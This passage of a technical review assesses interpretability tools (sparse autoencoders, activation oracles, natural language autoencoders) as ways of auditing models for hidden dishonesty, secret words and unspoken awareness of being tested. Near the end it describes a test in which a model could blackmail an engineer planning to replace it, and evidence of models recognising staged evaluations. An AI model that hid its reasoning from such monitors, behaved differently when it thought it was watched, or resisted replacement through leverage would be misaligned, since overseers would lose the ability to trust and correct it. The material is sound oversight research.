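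Researchers could instead rank latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. Massive activations distort this ranking too. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that point partly along it, if their other components cancel. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the latent looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a dictionary from another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

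As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

How much this affects published results depends on the dictionary. For each family of public dictionaries, the team divided the unexplained share outside the dominant direction by the total unexplained share. The median ratio was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, Alibaba's collection, but fell to about 1.03 when they left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as the dictionaries' makers had done in training. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, so massive activations do not account for the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B.

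### Candidate causes

At least four things could produce reconstruction error, and they have different consequences for an explainer.

The SAE may fit the activations badly, for example by making latents too weak or leaving many of them unused. On tokens with massive activations in three of Delisle and Tan's models, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, which left almost none to represent anything else. Better fitting has helped only a little so far. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but used a slower search to choose which latents should be active and how strongly. This reduced the unexplained share by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. The directions themselves may still be wrong, which a better search can't correct.

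The most hopeful explanation is that the error contains rare features that have no latents, since a larger or better-placed dictionary could learn them. These features would account for the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries get wider. The medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues, which were trained on a narrower domain, give further evidence. A linear map could predict less of their error than of the error left by general dictionaries, as would be expected if much of the linear error in general dictionaries came from medical features without latents.

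Rarity is a poor explanation for the errors on the verb task, though. Whether a subject is plural matters in a large share of English sentences, yet the errors of many successive layers seem to carry information about it. The project's team suspects that the model builds the feature up over several layers, so that no single layer's dictionary receives enough of it to give it a latent. Engels and colleagues found weaker evidence of such a link between layers, in that SAE outputs from earlier parts of Gemma 2 9B predicted up to about 10% of the error at layer 20. A dictionary covering several layers at once could have tested the idea, but when the project's team tried to train one, many of its latents were never active and the results were unusable. Shi and colleagues also point out that spreading a feature over layers doesn't by itself force an error at any one of them, because a dictionary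 could still give each layer's portion a latent.

The remaining candidate is structure that a sparse dictionary cannot represent efficiently at all. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which is always present and spreads over too many dimensions for a few latents to capture. The error then has three parts:

error = features without latents + dense component + mistakes in the learned latents

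Under this model, the linear error comes mostly from missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces. Widening the SAE removes only the error from missing features. The fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain at any width, as expected if there is a dense component. Curved features, such as the circle of weekdays, are a less likely source of permanent error, because an SAE with more latents can always approximate a curve more closely.

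To test the reasoning, the researchers used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. Noise in the activations represented the dense component, and noise in the reconstructions represented the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. So the estimates are trustworthy only if real activations resemble the output of an SAE, which is uncertain.

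If there is a dense component, an SAE of any width will leave out part of it, and the model may still use that part. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the latents, much as Delisle and Tan did for a single direction. This would improve the reconstruction, but an explainer would have nothing new to report until someone worked out what the channel's dimensions mean.

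## What do explainers trained on feature labels or questions learn to report?

An explainer that reads whole activations could in principle report the inspector's dishonesty even if no latent represents it. But it has to learn to put activations into words from examples with correct answers. Some researchers take these answers from the labels of SAE latents, and others from facts about the text the model was reading. Training rewards the explainer for matching those answers, whatever else the activation contains.

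### What a good label score shows

Researchers usually judge a label by how well it predicts which texts activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues tested how high this score can get when a dictionary has little chance to learn the model's features. They started each latent with a random direction and kept its cosine similarity with that direction at or above 0.8 throughout training. They trained the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, without this constraint.

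The dictionaries had about 74,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents from each dictionary, using up to 15 of the excerpts that activated each latent most strongly. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used only the label to judge whether each of 100 other excerpts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.50. Labels for the ordinary dictionary scored 0.90 on average, and labels for the mostly random one scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures).

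The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder had been free to learn. When the team fixed the encoder rows at random values instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. A good score is therefore evidence that a latent is active in a pattern that someone can describe, but it doesn't show that its direction matches one of the model's features.

The result is weaker evidence against dictionaries in general. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature f. A latent can still point along 0.8r + 0.6f, which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so training could still move the "random" directions toward features. Ordinary dictionaries also explained more of the variance (85%, compared with 79% for randomized ones), and in 21 of 30 comparisons they were significantly better at capturing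 a concept in a single latent. The team presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

Labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can yield label scores similar to those from a trained model. The SAEs may capture real structure in these networks, but it would be simple structure that exists without training.

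Part of the problem is probably that the test is easy. Suppose a latent is active only on backdated certificates, and its label is "official documents". If 2% of random excerpts mention official documents, the label is wrong on one of the 50 inactive excerpts and scores 0.99. An explainer trained on this label learns to report "official documents", and the score doesn't show that "backdated" is missing.

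### Training a model on dictionary labels

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests how much a language model can learn from such labels. The main experiment fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B to describe latents from dictionaries of its own activations, with about 131,000 latents per layer. The explainer receives a question such as what a certain direction means at a certain layer. In place of a word's embedding, the question contains the latent's direction. Training minimizes

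L = −(average of log p(label | direction, layer))

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the label on Neuronpedia. The explainer receives no text that activates the latent, so it has to learn how directions correspond to labels.

The researchers held out 1,550 latents for testing. They also tested the explainer on two kinds of input it had never trained on: whole activations, and differences between the activations for paired prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They scored the descriptions in two ways, both out of 100. For latents, a language model judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. For all three kinds of input, a model called a simulator used the description to predict how strongly each token of a text would match the direction, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

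One baseline copies the label of the training latent whose direction is most similar to the input. It estimates how well an explainer could do by memorizing labels. A second baseline inserts the input into an untrained copy of Llama at five different strengths and keeps the best of the five descriptions.

| Explainer | Latents: match with label | Latents: simulator | Whole activations: simulator | Differences: simulator |
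|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

These scores are comparable only within a column. The simulator's task is probably easier for whole activations, since they have a good deal in common with one another. The nearest-label baseline rises from 33.7 on latents to 38.9 on whole activations, even though a single latent's label should describe a whole activation less well. The trained Llama's rise from 45.1 to 49.7 therefore doesn't show that it describes whole activations better.

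The trained explainer's descriptions of latents scored slightly higher with the simulator than the labels it had learned from. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge gave the lowest score, and traced about 44% of these failures to poor labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. The rest involved very rarely active latents or errors by the judge. One latent with a poor label was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts, but its Neuronpedia label was about technical and computational terms.

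An explainer can correct random errors in its training labels, but not consistent ones. Suppose 100 latents with similar directions all respond to approval, and the labelling model calls 70 of them "approval" and gives the other 30 unrelated names. If the directions don't show which 30 are misnamed, the explainer does best by answering "approval" every time, which makes it more accurate than its labels. But if the labelling model was shown only the texts that activate the latents most strongly, and called all 100 "permits and certificates", the explainer will learn to give that label too.

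### Does the explainer go beyond its dictionary?

The trained Llama beat the nearest-label baseline by 11 points on whole activations and by 13 on differences, so it was doing more than retrieving one memorized label. It reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 1,024 training latents per layer, less than 1% of the total. Even the untrained Llama beat the baseline on whole activations, though choosing the best of five attempts helped it. The labels may therefore mostly teach the model how to express information it can already use, in which case its vocabulary could be wider than the dictionary's.

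The results for Qwen3-8B support this idea. Qwen learned to label Llama's latents almost as well as Llama did, but it scored only 21.1 on whole activations, far below the nearest-label baseline. Learning the labels was therefore not enough to describe a whole activation well. The explainers that did well on whole activations were Llama models whose own activations closely resembled the target's. The paper presents this as evidence of privileged access, the debated idea that a model can explain itself better than other models can.

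These results do not show that the explainer can name a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. A whole activation usually contains many latents, and the baseline can copy only one label, so the explainer could beat the baseline by combining several known labels. The held-out latents were also chosen at random, and many of them probably had similar latents in the training set because of feature splitting and because neighbouring layers represent much the same things. A stricter test would remove every latent related to dishonesty from the training set, at all layers, and then give the explainer activations that represent dishonesty. The simulator would also need checking, because its training data included Neuronpedia labels and it may favour descriptions that resemble them.

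Explainers also beat memorized labels with a different model and a different family of dictionaries. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the judge scored the match to the labels at 43% for an explainer based on the same model and 57% for one based on its instruction-tuned version, compared with 33% for the nearest label. All of these scores are well below the 76% for Llama, so results from one dictionary are a poor guide to an explainer's accuracy on another.

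### Answers from experiments

Researchers can avoid dictionary labels by training the explainer on the results of experiments on the model. In another part of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, an explainer learns to predict what happens when researchers replace some of a model's activations with activations from a different prompt. For example, if a model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and receives an activation from the same sentence about Rome, its answer may change from France to Italy. Because the correct answer comes from running the experiment, a dictionary doesn't limit what it can be.

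After training on such examples, Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome for its own activations exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 5% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the outcomes for Qwen, reached 54%. However, Qwen still predicted 60% of outcomes exactly when it was trained without being shown the inserted activation, so only about 4 percentage points depended on the activation. The explainer could usually work out the result from the text, because the question included the original prompt and where the change was made, and the prompt listed possible answers.

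### How activation oracles learn

Activation oracles are meant to answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in their training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four language models, training each copy to read the original model's activations. The training set for the open-weight models had about a million examples.

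| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | What tone or instructions the model is following | The instructions in the prompt |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | The labels of existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words come before or after | The text itself |

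This is cheap by the standards of language-model training. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation it has to read. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h lets the same oracle read activations of very different sizes, but it discards each activation's overall size. If one activation is exactly twice another, the oracle receives the same input for both. It can still compare the strengths of two features within an activation.

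In all three tasks, the correct answer is a fact about the text or the instructions, and nobody checks whether the model represents that fact. One training example uses the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" and asks whether the statement is true. The correct answer is no, and it would still be no if the model under study represented the statement as true. Training therefore rewards the oracle for being right about Paris, even if its answer is wrong about the model. The facts and the model's representations usually agree in ordinary text, so the difference is easy to miss. They are most likely to differ in an audit, which aims to find out whether a model represents something unexpected.

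### Recovering the text

Like other explainers, an oracle can often answer by recovering the input text from the activations, a shortcut called text inversion. The context prediction task, which makes up 60% of the training set, directly trains the oracle to do something close to this. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit the shortcut in the classification tasks by giving the oracle only one activation in two-thirds of the examples. With activations from a whole passage, it could answer many of the questions from the recovered text.

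Learning to predict text seems to help an oracle answer other kinds of questions. One oracle for Qwen3-8B was trained on 400,000 examples, all of them questions about system prompts and classifications. Another was trained on the same number of examples, but 60% of them were context prediction. The second oracle did better on most tests, including tests whose answers were not in the text.

One of these tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on the original model, named the word in 21% of cases when given activations from a prompt that demanded the word but did not contain it. The best earlier method that reads a model's internals managed 4%. In another test, the team taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food or sport, and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing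 only the person's name. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open-weight models. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

These scores are low, but higher than the zero that trained explainers scored in the earlier test with invented countries and foods. Karvonen's test assigned real foods and countries to people at random, which may partly explain the difference, because an oracle can more easily name pizza than a food that exists only in another model's fine-tuning data. The low scores may also be partly due to the models under study. They answered more than 80% of direct questions about the invented people correctly, but their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, when the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions. The facts may not have been robustly present in the activations that the oracle read.

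The team also tried adding dictionary labels to an oracle's training. They took 45,000 latents with labels that had scored above 80% and wrote four yes-or-no questions about each. In a related task, the oracle had to predict the texts that most strongly activate a latent. Training on this material made the oracle much better at describing latents, but it improved results on the audit tests only a little and sometimes made them slightly worse, so the team left it out of the final training set. A lack of dictionary vocabulary therefore doesn't seem to be the main thing preventing oracles from finding secret words.

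### Guesses that sound like findings

Oracles often guess wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. An oracle that names the secret word in 21% of cases usually names some other word in the remaining 79%, in the same kind of sentence, so an auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't tell which answers are right.

Yes-or-no questions have a further problem with rare properties, because the training set contains about as many yes answers as no answers. Suppose an oracle classifies replies as deceptive or honest and is right 90% of the time on each kind. If 10 of 1,000 replies are deceptive, it correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 99 honest ones, so more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

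The answer can also depend on how someone uses the oracle. In the secret-word test, a single activation from the marker that opens the model's turn worked noticeably better than activations from the whole prompt, but the whole prompt worked better in most other tests. On the secret-keeping tests, activations from the middle of the model worked better than those from three-quarters of the way through. For each of these tests, the researchers wrote two versions of the question and used validation examples to choose the better one. They point out that an auditor without known answers would struggle to choose the best activations this way.

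An oracle also gives no evidence for its answer. Huang and colleagues' decoder reads only a short list of concept scores, so an auditor can at least compare that list with the answer. If the decoder reports deception but none of the active concepts is related to deception, the auditor has a reason to doubt the answer. But this check depends on the concepts' labels, so a misleading label can make a correct answer look unsupported.

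### Learning not to report a word

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle was less useful when it was trained on the model being investigated. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word-guessing game, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained one oracle on activations from each copy and another on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. All the oracles answered the same training questions and differed only in which model supplied the activations. In the test, every oracle received the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

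The columns below show how often each kind of oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The results are for models that trained only on the game and gave hints when asked.

| What the model was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model with another secret | Oracle trained on a model with the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
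| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responding to demands for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed replies were phrases such as "I understand", which contain no clue to the word. An oracle that relied on recovering the text would fail there, so the 68% is good evidence that the original model's oracle used information in the activations. The other oracles almost completely lost this ability, including those trained on a model with a different secret. Training on the fine-tuned models therefore made the oracles worse at reading secrets in general, and made each one even worse at reading the secret of the model it was trained on.

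A likely explanation is that a model with the secret word "leaf" carries some trace of the word in a large share of its activations. The oracle's training questions are about reviews, system prompts and neighbouring words, and "leaf" is almost never the correct answer. Training could then teach the oracle to ignore the trace. If it also learned to ignore other signs of the game, that would account for the 4%.

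A model with two secrets allowed a cleaner comparison because different oracles could read the same activations. When this model was giving hints, the original oracle assigned a probability of 0.06 to "leaf" and 0.32 to "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned them 0.01 and 0.24, and the one trained on the "moon" model assigned them 0.07 and 0.14. Compared with the original, each of these two oracles had its largest proportional drop on its own word, so the blind spot is in the oracle rather than the model it reads.

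The oracles still contained the information. Simple classifiers trained on their late-layer activations identified which of the five secrets the model had in about 93% of tests on hints, compared with 20% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some activations in the training and test sets came from the same fine-tuned copies. A classifier could have learned to recognize a copy by some other trait without detecting the word.

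A second experiment strengthens the case. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that fine-tuning had made to the oracle, a few layers at a time. Removing the changes in layers 18 to 23, out of 36, raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the original oracle's level, but for "leaf" it rose only from 0.14 to about 0.29. The fine-tuned oracle must still have been receiving usable information about the word, and the changes in those layers kept much of it out of the answer. Each figure is based on 20 replies, and the experiment doesn't identify the exact computation responsible.

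The oracles did not become less confident on their own words, so an auditor could not rely on low confidence as a warning. On hints from the "leaf" model, the original oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.80 and gave "leaf" 0.63. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was wrong much more often but slightly more confident, giving its top answer 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28.

The effect was much weaker under two conditions. When half of the secret-keeping models' training data was ordinary chat, the three kinds of oracle recovered the word from hints in 78%, 73% and 66% of cases, in the order of the table. This condition is closer to how developers train real models, which learn many things at once. When the models had learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, the figures were 44%, 39% and 37%, so all the oracles did poorly and differed little. The experiment also covers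 only one base model and five common nouns, so it shows that an oracle can acquire a severe blind spot but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem in their audits by training each oracle on the original model and then applying it to fine-tuned versions. An auditor can do the same if a version of the model from before the suspicious training exists. But if the model acquired a hidden trait during its original training, the oracle would have to learn from activations that already contain the trait.

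## Does describing activations in ordinary language remove the limit?

Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text. It doesn't need such questions or a dictionary, and it can use any words that help. But its training rewards descriptions for how well the activation can be rebuilt from them, whether or not they are true.

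### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation h in place of one word's embedding. It writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into R(z), an estimate of h. Both copies train to reduce

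L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The method first scales every h to length 1, so a description earns nothing for reporting how large the activation was overall.

Training from scratch is unstable because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore begins with a warm start. It cuts off passages at random points and prompts Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next word. Claude receives the text but not the activation, so its answers are summaries of the text with a guess about what matters. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage an NLA typically explains 30% to 40%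 of the variance.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, does the rest. For each activation the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and those with a lower error than the group's average become more likely. Suppose that it describes the activation at "desk" in three ways, with invented errors:

| Description | Error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A report on a bridge | 0.40 | Less likely |
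| An official approves a bridge | 0.30 | No change |
| An official approves a bridge without seeing it | 0.20 | More likely |

The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. To keep the text readable, a penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Explained variance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 60% to 80% in the NLAs for three Claude models. Raising it from 38% to 71% for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

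### What free text adds and what it still omits

The clearest benefit is that researchers don't have to think of the concept in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, and in one case before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, then found some. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. NLAs may also recover information that a model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs and linear probes can miss.

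However, 20% to 40% of the variance remains unexplained, and a rare concept can easily fall into that part. In the bridge example, dishonesty accounts for 1 of the activation's squared length of 14. If the mean activation is zero, mentioning dishonesty would increase the variance explained on this activation by at most 7 percentage points. If only one activation in a thousand represents dishonesty, the average gain would be at most 0.007 points. Mentioning it also takes up some of the description's limited length (under 500 tokens for the Claude NLAs and 150 for the public ones).

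Some kinds of information also have no effect on the reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, which we can call north, south, east and west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but it doesn't increase the reward. If the reconstructor then guesses east, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, which is the same as guessing east without a description. In general, the best achievable error depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description.

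Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points north-east, a description that rules out north helps. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the usual gain in informativeness, with a smaller rise in false claims.

Each NLA also reads an activation from only one layer at one position, so it can't show how the model combined earlier information to produce that activation. Models may also hold some information in a form that they cannot put into words.

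### Do the words keep their ordinary meaning?

Denamganaï's thought experiment with swapped words shows that a verbalizer and reconstructor could share a private code. One way to check whether a real pair does is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already contained "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

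h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

In a second test, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit did not contain the answer. But the behaviour was brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit,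 so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. They conclude only that the state has some causal link to the choice. It could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

A second check is to reword the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their passages reduced explained variance only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences reduced explained variance much more, but shortening also removes information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes, though they expect enough training would produce them.

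Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in a small artificial setting. The NLAs were trained on template-generated texts, so the true content of each text was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A replacement reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer mostly ignored the false wording but still used the true claims, so the code was private to the original pair. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on public NLAs and found no sign of a private code for Qwen2.5-7B and some sign of one for Gemma-3-12B. A private code did not explain why readers learned so little from the text in either case.

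### False claims

Readers can directly check what a description states about the input text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of those naming a person, place or work and 24% of those about details. The false claims tend to be close to the truth. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

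The public NLAs are less accurate. Lek and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of the claims from four of them had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions answered 79% to 86% of simple questions about the texts correctly, and nearly always picked the true continuation from ten options. One example suggests how inaccurate descriptions can still be informative. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contains "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are wrong, but together they convey that a full name comes next and roughly how it sounds.

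Such errors are easy to learn because the reward applies to a description as a whole. If the best description of the inspector's sentence had "tunnel" instead of "bridge" and an error of 0.25, it would still score better than the other two, and training would make the false word more likely along with the rest. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. The rate of false claims nevertheless stayed roughly flat over time. In the reruns by Lek and colleagues on three smaller models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

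To find out how much the warm start matters, Zhang and Turner changed Claude's summaries for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 of its 780 steps, since a fixed sentence takes up space and carries no information. It also removed nearly all of a love of Carthage that Claude had woven into the summaries. But when they asked Claude for summaries that were entirely false, the results were much worse:

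| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the final NLA | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the final NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text. The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, so it is hard to tell from their explained variance that one of them is more than 99% wrong. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when told to invent everything else. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 67%. Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate, even though its explained variance is lower, at 61%.

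Dingeto tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For the public Qwen2.5-7B NLA, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2% by 28% gives about 7%, but this is only a rough guide because the two tests differ so much. Masking the content words made the reconstruction collapse, while paraphrasing did not, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

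Probes recovered specific facts from the same activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so the activations may not contain most details. The warm start probably makes invented details more common, because the prompt for Claude's summaries invited specific examples from the text. A verbalizer that has learned to include details has to make them up when the activation doesn't contain them.

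Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations. After this training, new NLAs in the artificial setting stated those facts correctly almost every time. In a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, a probe could read the facts reliably, but the verbalizer got only 44% to 46% of them right. The method also requires someone to choose the facts beforehand, so it loses the main advantage of an open vocabulary.

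### Identifying without describing

Claims about the input are easy to check against the text. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned with claims about what the model is doing. For example, a description might say "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. An auditor wants to know the second half, but if it adds nothing to the reconstruction, a false account of the state's purpose would score just as well. The deletion experiment doesn't show whether claims of this second kind affect the reconstruction, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

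Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept much of this, since they treat descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Circuit graphs confirmed this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are least available where auditors most need them, such as when testing for strategic deception in a model that nobody built to be deceptive. They propose listing claims about a state's role separately and marking them as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. The editing method from the rhyme experiment would make some of these checks easy to run.

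Their argument shows what the score cannot guarantee, but not how often descriptions fail in practice. Denamganaï measured this for two public NLAs. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation, then wrote altered versions by changing one or two claims. A second language model tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. Its ranking score was scaled so that 0% matches a baseline with mismatched descriptions and 100% is perfect ranking. The score was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% for a judge that read the conversation. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

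Another test covered a fact about the model's own processing, whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The problem does not seem specific to NLAs, since an activation oracle's answers and the logit lens did not match the probe either. An auditor using such descriptions on the inspector's sentence would learn that the activation concerns the approval of a bridge, but hardly anything about whether the model represents the approval as honest.

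### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The most prominent use of NLAs depends on a claim about the model's state. Developers test how a model behaves in staged situations, and the results mean less if the model recognises the staging. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in a transcript with no mention of a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

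To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found a sign of it in any of the descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no transcript contained any stated suspicion. Anthropic's plain-language summary gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for real conversations with users.

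A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The figure for real conversations suggests that fewer than about one description in 5,000 contains this error there, although the error could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

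Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. They compared tests with real use, and they also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were too small to be conclusive. The team then computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.

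Šekrst and Geld object that these manipulations show only that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The objection is strongest for SWE-bench, where descriptions mention the benchmark's task format by name. The vector is harder to explain as formatting because it came from an explicit statement about testing. But that experiment shows only that the NLA can report such a signal when researchers insert it, and leaves open whether the signal was already there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, and do not treat 26% as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

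The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly. Sampling is part of the reason. If 60 of a response's 3,000 tokens carried signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them 36% of the time. But the descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the open statement of suspicion, which sampling can't explain. The absence of suspicion in an NLA's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

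### Is a description only a summary of the input?

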